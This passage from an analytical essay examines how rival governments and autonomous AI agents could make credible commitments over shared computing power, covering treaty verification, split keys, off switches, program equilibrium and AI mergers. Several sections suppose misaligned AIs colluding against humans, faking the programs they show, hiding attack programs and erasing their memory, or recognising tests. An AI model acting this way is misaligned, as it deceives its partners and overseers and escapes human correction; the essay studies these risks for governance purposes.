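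Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest giving agents less information about their rivals. This seems to conflict with Hendrycks and Khoja's call for transparency and with Fearon's work, which implies that hidden strength can cause wars. The disagreement arises because the race model leaves out bargaining, so information about a weak rival is useful only for attacking it. When the parties can bargain, the same information helps them find terms that both prefer to war. Secrecy therefore seems useful mainly when the parties already can't reach a deal.

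Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think bargaining between agents would usually fail, because the leader could accept the follower's concessions and then attack anyway. They say large gains from trade might change this. Even if they are too pessimistic, their inequality is useful for judging a proposed deal, because a follower that the leader can eliminate at will has no bargaining power.

A nuclear-armed state that falls six months behind in AI has an advantage the model doesn't include, because it already has a defence that a new agent would have to build. Several human-led powers could therefore survive a large gap in AI capability, unless the leader's AI found a way to neutralise the others' weapons. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who also criticise the sabotage proposal, doubt that one state could gain such a decisive advantage and note that the United States and China are probably only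 months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that recursion could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming one.

### Who could punish a cheat

The political scientist Barbara Walter has made the strongest case for outside guarantors. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, Walter (1997) found that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, compared with 20% of civil wars. Enemies in civil wars were often willing to talk, and held formal negotiations in 17 of the 41 wars. Nearly all of those talks produced at least a draft ceasefire, but in *Designing Transitions from Civil War*, Walter counts only 8 of the 17 as ending in a settlement that the parties signed and carried out.

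Walter argues that states can make peace and keep their armies, but the two sides in a civil war have to merge theirs. Disarming in stages still leaves each side eventually unable to defend itself, and even a 5% risk of annihilation may be too much. New courts and police can't reassure anyone while former enemies run them. In Sudan, rebels delayed signing a peace agreement until the Ethiopian emperor Haile Selassie personally guaranteed their safety.

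Walter found that negotiations always succeeded when an outside power agreed to enforce the terms and usually failed when none did. This result comes from only 17 negotiations, and outside powers may prefer to guarantee deals that already look likely to hold. Walter also accepts that a guarantee can't end a war the parties would rather continue. Her book *Committing to Peace* adds that the parties need guaranteed places in the first post-war government as well as protection while they disarm.

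A credible guarantor must have its own interest in the peace, enough force to punish either side, and a visible way to show it will act, such as troops already in place. No state has enough force to punish both the United States and China. A country that supplied essential chip-making equipment could threaten to cut off whichever side cheated, and the only maker of the most advanced machines is based in the Netherlands. But an embargo would not affect the chips the cheating side already owned, and the Netherlands relies on the United States for its defence.

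The lack of a guarantor may matter less than it seems, because more than half of the wars between states ended in negotiation even though both sides stayed armed and had no government above them. This suggests that A and B should each keep a data centre that the other can't switch off. If they moved all their chips into one complex, they would be much more like the two sides in a civil war, and would need a guarantor that doesn't exist. Sabotaging a shared complex would still hurt both sides, though, so they might want to pool some of their chips and keep the rest in their own data centres.

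Human states would want to prevent a war between AI agents, since people could be among the casualties. It is less certain that they could punish an agent for breaking the deal, because the damage they can do would probably shrink relative to the agents' output, as it does in Mohseni's model. But a guarantor doesn't always have to be stronger than both parties. Human states could help two equally strong agents stay equal, though they couldn't protect an agent that had fallen well behind. If two agents each have a strength of 100 and human states have 10, human states can give whichever agent is attacked the advantage by joining its side. Once one agent reaches 120, the other would be weaker even with human help.

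The agents would also have to trust people who might prefer to shut them both down. Saklakov mentions that two misaligned AIs might cooperate against humans instead of competing with each other, and they would have more reason to do so if people kept threatening to intervene.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein are more hopeful, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. They also imagine a world with many superintelligent agents, each with a 10% chance of being aligned with humanity. About a tenth would then take humanity's side. This holds only if the agents' chances are fairly independent. If developers trained them all similarly, one mistake could leave none of them aligned.

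Other agents might be better guarantors than people. If there were five agents of similar strength, four could punish the fifth for breaking a deal, although each might prefer to leave the punishing to the others. If there were only two, they would have to build any enforcer together.

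## How governments sharing AI could bind themselves

No outside power can punish both governments A and B, so they have to make their own promises credible. In the three-round dispute over the data-centre complex, A promised B 50 from round two but stood to gain 20 by breaking its word. The promise becomes credible if breaking it would also bring A a loss of more than 20, or if A can no longer break it.

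An expensive gesture made today does not bind a government to its promise. If A spends 30 on a show of goodwill, the money is gone whether or not A keeps its promise, so attacking in round two still gains it 20. Patell and Guest (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Demonstrating Restraint*, which examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. An aggressive government would willingly pay for such gestures, because they would protect it from attack until it was strong enough to strike. A binding promise therefore needs a penalty that falls only on a government that breaks its word.

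B doesn't need to be certain, though. If A would give it only 10 after breaking its promise, B still prefers peace as long as it thinks A is more than 75% likely to keep the promise. Patell and Guest are also more hopeful once they allow for a rival's doubts. The rival may not be sure that AI can deliver a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain it first or that it would last, so a modest increase in trust might be enough to prevent a war.

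### What human institutions add to a promise

Ratification shows that a promise has support beyond the leader who made it. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, which usually takes votes from both parties. But leaving a treaty can be much easier than joining one. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on the president's decision alone.

Legislatures may also control the decision to go to war, but AI creates a new gap in that control. Patell and Guest describe how US administrations justified air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without prior approval from Congress, by arguing that the strikes didn't amount to "hostilities" or to war in the constitutional sense. A 2014 bill would have required consultation before a significant armed conflict, defined as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and lasts, or is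 expected to last, more than a week. An attack run by AI might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within an hour. Congress could close this gap with a law that applies to attacks based on their effects rather than on who carries them out, but the law would also have to require a vote before the attack.

Courts have been reluctant to hold governments to treaties. When President Carter ended the US defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued, and in 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed the case. Courts are better at enforcing narrow duties, such as ordering a company to hand over its records to inspectors. If AI ran a ministry that received a court order, a system built to put courts first might comply more reliably than officials who delay, but one built to put the minister first would make the order worthless whenever the minister opposed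 it.

Voters can punish a leader for breaking a promise, but Patell and Guest doubt that Americans would want to if the victim were a foreign adversary and the United States seemed to benefit. If AI did most of the state's work, elections would still matter, but strikes and refusals to serve would matter much less.

That leaves a government's record, which Patell and Guest see two reasons to discount. Good behaviour by a country that others can still punish is weak evidence of how it would behave if they couldn't, and both leaders and their aims change. AI adds another problem, because a state that replaces its AI systems every year may have no relevant record at all. It might make up for this by letting rivals test each new system in thousands of simulated crises, which a cabinet would not agree to undergo. But good behaviour in simulations wouldn't guarantee good behaviour in a real crisis.

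### Counting chips and watching what they do

These weaknesses are why most proposals add technical checks. One of the most detailed comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. It published a draft treaty in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of the draft followed in May 2026. The checks would work as follows:

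1. Monitors track AI chips from the factory onwards. This is feasible because Nvidia designs most of them and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply.
2. Owners move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored site.
3. Anyone who plans a training run of more than 10²² operations reports the code, the data and the expected amount of computing. American and Chinese inspectors at the site both have to approve the run, and monitors can pause it.
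4. Runs above 10²⁴ operations are banned, as is further training of an existing model above 10²³.
5. Short-notice inspections, protected whistleblowers and each country's own intelligence services look for anything that nobody declared.

The draft's limits are strict enough to ban training runs a tenth the size of the one for GPT-4, which was released in 2023 and took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The limit on cluster size is consistent with the limits on training, since by a rough calculation 16 H100 chips running at 40% of their rated speed would need 18 days to reach 10²² operations and about five years to reach 10²⁴.

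According to Patell and Guest, a rival needs to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are safe and that there are no powerful systems it doesn't know about. Inspectors can learn a lot about the chips they see, but the second belief is much harder to establish, because inspecting known data centres can't prove that there are no others. The number of operations used in training is also only a rough guide to what a system can do. If training methods became three times as efficient every year, then after three years a run of 4 × 10²² operations would achieve what takes 10²⁴ today. MIRI's draft therefore restricts some research on algorithms and lets a technical body lower the thresholds.

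Confidence could collapse without anyone cheating. Suppose A has a million chips and its register is 99.9% accurate. The other 1,000 chips are unaccounted for only because of record-keeping errors, but they would be enough for more than 60 clusters of the size at which the rules begin. B has to decide whether the gap is a clerical error or a secret programme. Refusing to let inspectors see a trade secret can look just as suspicious.

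### Dividing the key to a model

A and B could also ensure that neither can use their strongest shared model without the other. They would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and split the key between them.

The simplest method uses addition. Suppose the key is the digit 7. A receives a random digit, say 4, and B receives the digit that brings the total to 7, in this case 3. If a total goes above 9, they keep only the last digit. A could have received a 4 whatever the key was, so it learns nothing about the key from its own part. The same method works for real keys, which are dozens of digits long.

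The parties can also bring in a third holder and let any two of the three unlock the model. If the key is 7, for example, it can be hidden as the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph. Each holder gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can combine their points to draw the line and find the key, but a single point is compatible with every possible key. B could then no longer block the model by refusing to cooperate, but A and the third holder could start it without B.

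A split key prevents any single holder from unlocking the stored model weights, provided nobody kept a complete key when it was created, but other copies of the weights may exist. The chips also need them decrypted, so while the model runs, the weights' protection depends entirely on the security of the site. An unexplained login there could destroy B's trust in the arrangement. So could learning that A had trained an equally good model, because B's half of the key would then give it no control over what A could do.

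### Shared off switches and chips held hostage

A divided key controls who can start a system, and an off switch stops one that is already running. Two governments sharing a system have to decide whether either can use the switch alone or both must agree. If either can use it alone, each can end the other's misuse, but each can also threaten a shutdown to get something else it wants. If both must agree, a government that is misusing the system can veto the shutdown. The governments could also build chips that stop unless both renew their permission every week. Either government could then stop the system by withholding permission, much as if it had its own switch.

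Parties with an equal right to press the switch can still have unequal power. If A would lose 5 from a week's shutdown, because it has a second site, and B would lose 30, A can threaten a shutdown much more credibly than B can.

A successful rehearsal proves only that the switch stopped those chips on that day. Copies might be running elsewhere, and a government might not accept the losses in a real emergency. The parties would lose confidence if they kept postponing rehearsals, or if one of them replaced the hardware without a joint inspection. The technology also needs work, and Patell and Guest cite an estimate that chips with flexible built-in guarantees might take several years to develop.

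They also suggest that A could keep some of its chips in a country it doesn't control, use them remotely, and forfeit them if it attacks B. In the three-round example, chips worth more than 20 would be enough to deter A. If A had an even chance of taking them back by force, they would have to be worth more than 40. Money would work less well, because A would eventually want it back and could attack once it was returned, whereas A can keep using the chips while another country holds them. But a deposit large enough to deter A today might be too small once AI had made A much richer.

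### An AI that enforces the agreement

An enforcing AI could combine these tools. A and B would write the terms into its instructions, train it to follow them, test it jointly and then let it monitor both sides' chips and cut off whoever broke the agreement. Patell and Guest discuss some related but less ambitious ideas. Each government could instruct its own AI to respect other countries' sovereignty, and so to refuse orders that would violate it. Weapons could also be built to fire only in response to an attack.

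Joint tests would show that one version of the system behaved as agreed in the situations A and B tested. They would still need to know that the system in use was the tested version, and that it would behave as agreed in situations nobody had foreseen. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse requests reliably. Even a system that always refused to design weapons might help with ordinary research that someone later used to build them.

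The enforcing AI's successors pose a harder problem. If it helps to design the next version, that version has to carry the same guarantee. Patell and Guest consider a rule under which each system would help to build only successors that follow the same rule. They point out that this would be extremely difficult and would work against one of the main safeguards in AI, people's ability to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A bad rule could also become permanent.

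A ruling would probably test the parties' trust the most. Suppose the AI cuts off A's chips three times in a year and B's once. A might have broken the rules more often, or B's engineers might have biased the system, and A can't easily tell which. Letting the parties appeal to a panel of people from both countries would help, but the more freely the panel can overrule the AI, the more the agreement depends on the people it was supposed to bind.

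### One AI with two owners

An AI that works for both governments also needs a rule for how much weight to give each one's wishes. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves that fixing these weights in advance, for example at half each, can leave both governments worse off than necessary if they have different beliefs about the world.

In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. Neither cares about the colour, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. A robot that gives them equal weight will always cut the cake in half, giving each owner 20, because two halves are worth 40 in total and a whole cake is worth only 30.

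Suppose the robot instead gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this to equal halves. They have in effect bet on the cake's color, since their beliefs about it can't both be right.

Critch and Russell show that every efficient policy has this form. A policy is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other policy would be better for one owner without being worse for the other, with each judging by their own beliefs before the AI starts work. To follow such a policy, the AI has to do two things. It uses each owner's own beliefs to judge what would be good for that owner, and it multiplies each owner's weight by the probability that the owner had given to what the AI then observed. If the starting weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and those probabilities are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the first owner's new share of the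 weight is

*w*₁*p*₁ / (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂)

If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, and Bob's becomes 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.9 × 30 = 27 and cutting it in half scores 20, so the robot gives it all to her. If Alice and Bob had each been only 60% confident in their predictions, the weights would have become 0.6 and 0.4. Giving Alice the whole cake would have scored 18, so the robot would have cut it in half. The weights never change if the owners agree about everything the robot might observe.

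Bob might not accept this result. He liked the policy before anyone saw the cake, but now he gets nothing when he could have had half. Critch and Russell acknowledge that such contracts help only if the owners are still willing to honour them once the bets are settled, and they leave to future work the case in which owners keep some control over the AI. Governments would almost certainly keep some control. In Fearon's example of two rivals dividing $100, each could get $30 from a war, so neither would honour a bet that left it with nothing. Losses can also build up quickly, since a second independent observation with the same odds would cut Bob's share of the weight to about 1%.

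A guaranteed minimum would make the deal safer. Suppose the cake can be cut into quarters, a quarter is worth 10 and three-quarters are worth 25. If the loser always keeps a quarter, each owner expects 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5. That is less than 27 but more than 20, and the loser has no reason to break the deal if fighting would get it less than 10. A and B could therefore let their shares of the computing power change with events, as long as neither share fell below what that side could get by fighting.

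Even then, the minister who must accept the loss may not be the one who made the bet, and may never have shared the beliefs that made it attractive. The two governments could also disagree about what the AI had observed. Bets on facts both can check, such as whether a power station opened on time, would be safer than bets on whether a new model was dangerous. Critch and Russell also assume that the owners know each other's real beliefs, which rival governments have good reasons to hide.

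### Two designs for a treaty

MIRI's draft would give most of the power to two states. A more recent proposal builds on Hendrycks and colleagues' idea of deterring dangerous projects by threatening to sabotage them, but would spread the power to intervene among many states.

| | MIRI's draft | Deterrence by many states |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Prevent superintelligence | Develop advanced AI safely under an international body |
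| Where the chips are | At monitored sites in each country | Mostly at a few internationally supervised sites |
| Who governs | The United States and China, which must agree | A strong executive that member states can check |
| Who can halt dangerous work | A technical body, under the council of the two states | The international body, or a minority of members, perhaps 30% |
| Last resort | Cyber or military action by signatories | Strikes by any state able to carry them out |

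The two designs have almost opposite weaknesses, but both address the commitment problem by trying to stop the balance of power from shifting. MIRI's would halt the most dangerous development, and the other would share the results of that development.

The council in MIRI's draft treaty acts only by consensus and must approve short-notice inspections. Unless the full text takes away an accused member's vote, the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The other could then use force on its own, because the draft allows signatories to do so in an emergency or after other measures have failed. The council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. The treaty would therefore add warnings and procedures but still depend on the threat of sabotage.

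If 30% of members can shut down a project, two powerful states can't keep it running by agreeing to ignore a danger. But in a body of ten states, any three could stop everyone's work by mistake, or refuse to restart it until they got a concession. Pooling most of the chips also brings back the problem of disarming after a civil war. The proposal relies on states still being able to attack the sites, which would be built far from cities for that reason. This would reassure states with long-range missiles more than other states.

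Under MIRI's proposal, a state would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving, and the others could use that time to make sure it didn't keep the means to build superintelligence. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires only three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. A longer notice period helps only if the departing state gives the others access, and a state that wanted to build superintelligence quickly would have little reason to do so.

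### What governments and companies have agreed so far

MIRI imagines states taking smaller steps before signing its treaty. They would start with a joint promise not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials, warn each other of large training runs and test methods of verification. By early December 2026, the United States and China had reached roughly the stage of setting up a channel.

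The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. Singer (2026) explained in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted the United States to relax its export controls on chips. Singer thought a narrow discussion of how to test for the most extreme risks had a better chance in 2026, partly because China had begun to invest more in safety.

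In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the US statement uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent later said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

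The channel still lacked basic details in mid-November. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements didn't explain who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo points out that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. An AI agent breaking into computers in the other country might be one trigger. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thinks the September summit's limited results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

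Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. Either promise would be very hard to verify. An inspector might confirm that an officer had pressed a button, but not that the officer had understood the AI's plan or felt free to reject it.

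Much of this also seems to depend on Trump and Xi personally. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* quotes Trump telling Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". He may mean it, but a promise with that condition ends when either man leaves office. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump also used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules on AI.

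In the United States, Trump and six companies signed an accord in late September on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists deadlines that the government and the companies set on 3 December. Each company is to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance.

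These steps could produce information that a rival government would want, but the companies choose and pay the auditors. Triolo says the US–China channel needs a duty to report incidents, which is not among the milestones on CNA's list.

Companies' own promises are even easier to withdraw. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic had made the promise alone, so keeping it could have meant falling behind companies that had made no such promise. Anthropic might find it easier to keep a promise to pause if its competitors also paused, but it would then need a way to check that they had.

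## How autonomous agents could bind themselves to one another

Two AI agents that share the data-centre complex have no legislature, court or voters to hold them to their promises. But unlike governments, they may be able to show each other the programs that will make their decisions, and to replace themselves with a single successor that serves both.

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys ways that several powerful AI systems might make promises the others could believe. In Leskelä's account, an agent can commit itself if it can accurately show others what it will do. A good method should work for many kinds of promise and many AI designs, and the resulting deals should be worth more than the resources the method uses. None of the surveyed methods clearly meets all these criteria.

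### Promises written into programs

Suppose A and B must each decide, once and at the same moment, whether to respect the other's half of the complex (cooperate) or grab part of it (defect). The payoffs, with A's first, are:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

As in Salib and Goldstein's game between people and AI, both players defect, and each gets 1 instead of 3. This kind of game is called a prisoner's dilemma.

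The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz changed what the players choose. In Tennenholtz (2004), *Program Equilibrium*, each player hands in a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Suppose A and B both hand in this one:

*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each agent gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program defects and A gets at most 1. Neither agent can gain by changing only its own program, which makes the pair a program equilibrium. The agents cooperate even though they play only once and no one is there to punish cheating.

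The rule is so rigid that one extra space in A's text would lead both programs to defect. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) designed programs that can cooperate without having identical texts and that never cooperate with a program that defects against them. A related program searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

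Two such programs can cooperate even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Under the theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself. If the statement "both programs cooperate" has a short enough proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes the statement true. The theorem then implies that such a proof exists, as long as the programs are allowed to search through long enough proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) re-derived this result in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* and had a computer check the reasoning.

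Agents that can read each other's programs still have to bargain over who gets what before they submit them. Tennenholtz proves that a program equilibrium can produce any feasible result that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff, which in this game is 1. For example, the programs could have B always cooperate and A cooperate half the time. A would then expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4, and B would expect 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Either would get only 1 by deviating, so this unequal deal is as stable as the equal one. But if A submits the version that favours A, and B submits the version that favours B, the texts differ and each gets 1.

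### When an agent can't check which program is running

So far we have assumed that A runs the program it shows to B. Suppose instead that A shows B the agreed text but runs a program that always defects. B's program finds a match and cooperates, so A gets 5 and B gets nothing. B can foresee this and could deceive A in the same way, so both go back to defecting.

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If each player can always swap its program for one that acts differently but looks the same to the other player, letting them read each other's programs adds no new stable outcomes, so both still defect in the prisoner's dilemma. This leaves aside outcomes in which players choose their programs at random.

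An imperfect check may be enough when little is at stake. Suppose B might catch a swap before acting, and defects if it does. A then gets 1 if B catches the swap and 5 if B doesn't. Keeping its word gets A 3, which is better on average as long as B catches more than half of all swaps. If a successful betrayal gave A the whole complex, worth 100, B would have to catch about 98% of swaps.

B could also test how A behaves in invented situations, including ones in which A would gain from betrayal. This works only if A can't tell a test from a real situation. Duclaux and colleagues compare this difficulty to one that human evaluators already face, since AI systems may recognise a test.

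To test how much information agents need about each other, Duclaux and colleagues ran simulations with eight simple programs. Each program received a signal about which opponent it faced, ranging from useless (0) to exact (1). A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that it faced an opponent it would choose to cooperate with.

When the programs had to be 80% confident, both players defected in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and in simulations where the more successful programs spread, every population ended up cooperating. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate at a transparency of 0.14 or less, while those that required certainty needed an exact signal.

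The thresholds depend on these eight programs and on one set of payoffs, so we can't use them to estimate how much two powerful agents would need to know. Some of the results also depend on an unproven assumption about the length of certain proofs, and under the opposite assumption there is no single threshold. But if real agents behaved even roughly this way, a small loss of transparency, such as A encrypting a few more of its records, could suddenly end a cooperative arrangement.

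### Transparency, arbitrators and networks of trust

Leskelä doubts that advanced AI systems will be able to read each other in the way these models require. Early writing on the subject often imagined agents with tidy designs and explicit goals, but today's systems are huge neural networks that nobody designed in detail. They may remain as opaque to one another as human brains are. People may even have the advantage, because their shared evolutionary history adapted them to judging one another's honesty, while two AI systems with different designs and training might have nothing comparable.

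Agents that wanted to be trusted could redesign themselves to be easier to read. Leskelä thinks this might happen eventually, in which case early agents would be poor at making credible promises and later ones much better. That improvement would do little to help A and B if the agents fighting over the complex were early ones.

Even a perfectly readable agent could cheat. Before its redesign, A might hide a program on an outside server, set it to attack B in a year, and then erase its own memory of doing so. B would find only good intentions when it inspected A. A more capable agent might also hide its plans where a less capable one wouldn't know to look.

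A and B could instead ask a third system to check their promises. Leskelä describes an arbitrator with far more computing power than any of the agents it examines. The agents would build it together so that none of them could secretly bias it. It would report whether each agent meant what it promised, but wouldn't punish anyone. Companies or safety organisations could also build the arbitrator in advance, or an agent that the others already trusted might offer the service for its own benefit.

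More computing power might not be enough to determine whether an agent is honest. Biologists have mapped the connections between all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, yet they still can't explain most of what its nervous system does. Leskelä expects an arbitrator would have to judge honesty partly from an agent's history and from small inconsistencies in its behaviour, as a detective does.

The arbitrator also has to stay ahead of the agents as they improve, and the agents have to pay for it. If reliable promises are worth 30 a year to A and B together and the arbitrator costs 20, they will keep it, but not if the gains later fall to 10. Leskelä suggests that this might not matter, because by then the agents would have made their most valuable deals and settled into cooperation. That could be true of a one-off exchange, but a deal to divide computing power every year needs trust every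 year, and A could wait until the arbitrator had gone and then break it.

A bigger worry is that the arbitrator would be more powerful than A or B. Leskelä accepts that if the arbitrator punished cheats, there would no longer really be several independent powers. An arbitrator that only gave verdicts would be less threatening, but the agents would still have to trust that it had no goals of its own and would never acquire any.

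Agents could use fewer resources by building on trust that already exists. Suppose A and B contain many of the same components and can understand each other, while B and C have dealt with each other for years. A and C can then make a deal through B, although neither can judge the other directly. A long chain might not be very reliable. If each agent's judgment of the next is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, a chain of three judgments is right only 73% of the time. B might also want a large share of the gains for acting as go-between, or accept a bribe to lie. Leskelä regards the idea as a rough sketch whose usefulness depends on which agents trust each other. The method can't help if A and B are the only agents left.

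Reputation has limits too, because an agent that plans to betray its partners when the stakes are high has good reason to be honest while they are low. Leskelä thinks this is a particular problem if the stakes keep rising, since the winner of a late round might eliminate everyone else and never need a reputation again. The agents could reduce this risk by splitting large decisions into many small ones, much as Salib and Goldstein recommend small, repeated trades.

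### Merging into one successor

The software engineer Wei Dai (2008) suggested a more radical solution in *trade or merge?*, which compares two AI systems to two companies that can either trade or merge. Trade involves constant bargaining and enforcement. A merger avoids some of that, but the owners of the new company have to monitor managers and staff who have their own interests. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals, then giving it everything they own. They would have to check the new AI only while they were building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than checking what an existing AI is running.

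If this worked, it would remove the commitment problem, because there would no longer be a separate A that could gain by betraying B. One published scenario includes a treaty of this kind, carried out by a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1.

The agents would need to choose their successor's combined goal carefully. Suppose A wants to discover prime numbers, B wants to calculate digits of pi, and each values every additional result equally. A chip can find 10 primes or calculate 1,000 digits a day. A successor that maximised the total number of results would use every chip for pi. If it counted each prime as 100 digits, it would value every division of the chips equally, including one that left A with nothing. A and B could instead have it maximise the number of primes multiplied by the number of digits, which is largest when each project gets half of the chips. If A and B also disagreed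 about the facts, they would face the problem that Critch and Russell found with fixed weights in an AI that has two owners.

The handover might be easier than disarmament after a civil war. Suppose A and B have 100 chips each and each gives the successor 10 at a time. After the first transfer they have 90 each and the successor has 20, so an agent that stopped and attacked would have 90 chips against the 110 held by the other agent and the successor. An attacker's position would get worse with each transfer. Unlike the two sides in the civil wars Walter studied, A and B would be giving their chips to a system that shared their goals. But if one of them had secretly biased the successor, the other would lose everything.

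Human rivals can't merge like this. After Ferdinand of Aragon married Isabella of Castile, their crowns eventually passed to one grandson, Charles, but nobody could make him want a weighted average of what his grandparents wanted. States can unite too, but their citizens keep their own loyalties and may later want to separate.

The main objection to Dai's proposal is that neural networks don't contain a list of goals to copy out and average. Leskelä links merging to agents whose goals have a compact, formal description. Averaging the internal numbers of two networks that developers trained separately usually produces one that doesn't work, and if the two have different designs, the numbers don't correspond. A and B could write down a joint goal and train a new system to pursue it. But they are in this position because their developers tried to give them one set of goals and they ended up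 with another. A and B would have to give the new system the goals they intended, which their developers failed to do with them, and they might not know their own goals well enough to write them down.

Dai also considers minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. They might need a trusted third party to confirm that each had done so. Groups of such minds could keep combining until only two groups were left, and then there would be no third party to confirm the next rewrite.

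Merging could be bad for people even if it kept the peace among AIs. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, a forum post, argues that AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves. If so, there would be little basis for Robin Hanson's hope that people could live safely under the same laws as AIs. The post adds that an AI that people can shut down or correct probably couldn't merge with one that they can't. If merging brought a large advantage, AIs under human control would miss out on it, and their owners would be under pressure to give up that control.

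### Which copy has to keep the promise

A treaty binds a state, and new governments inherit it. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia declared that it would continue to meet the Soviet Union's treaty obligations. No such convention exists for AI agents. An agent might make a promise while running on 50 servers, start 1,000 more copies the next day and retrain them all within a month. It might also have launched simpler programs that keep running without it. Leskelä notes that an agent could be honest about its own intentions and still fail to mention something it had already started.

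Copying also makes it easier to escape blame. A could create a copy, have it steal some of B's chips, then delete it and claim that it had malfunctioned. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues point out in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) that AI agents that can be started and ended at will may lack the stable reputations that long-term cooperation depends on.

B could deal only with the exact version of A that made the promise, as Tennenholtz's program does. But then A could never fix a bug without ending the agreement. If B accepted any version that differed only slightly from the last, a long series of small updates could produce an agent with different goals.

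Attaching the promise to the chips might work better. Whatever system ran on A's half of the complex would have to keep A's promises, and A would forfeit some of its chips if any copy broke a promise. A would then have a good reason to control its copies, but B would have a reason to hack one and make it break a promise. A copy hidden outside the complex could also attack B without putting its own chips at risk.

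### Threats become more believable too

An agent that can make a binding promise may also be able to make a binding threat. Suppose agent A shows agent B a program that A can no longer change. The program will cooperate half the time if B always cooperates, and will otherwise always defect. B gets 1.5 by giving in and at most 1 by refusing, so B gives in, and A gets 4 instead of the 3 it would get if both always cooperated.

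B would like to make the same threat before A does. If both make it at once, neither meets the other's condition, so both defect and get 1. Similarly, each agent might commit itself to wrecking the complex unless it got 60% of the chips. Both can't get 60%, so the complex would be wrecked however the chips were divided. Agents that can make binding promises could therefore end up racing to make the first demand.

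Leskelä thinks threats may be harder to make credible than offers. If a rival can believe a commitment only after a long and demanding inspection, it will willingly inspect an offer of trade but may refuse to inspect a threat. The agents could also build their arbitrator to refuse to certify threats, much as the law won't enforce a kidnapper's contract to kill the hostages.

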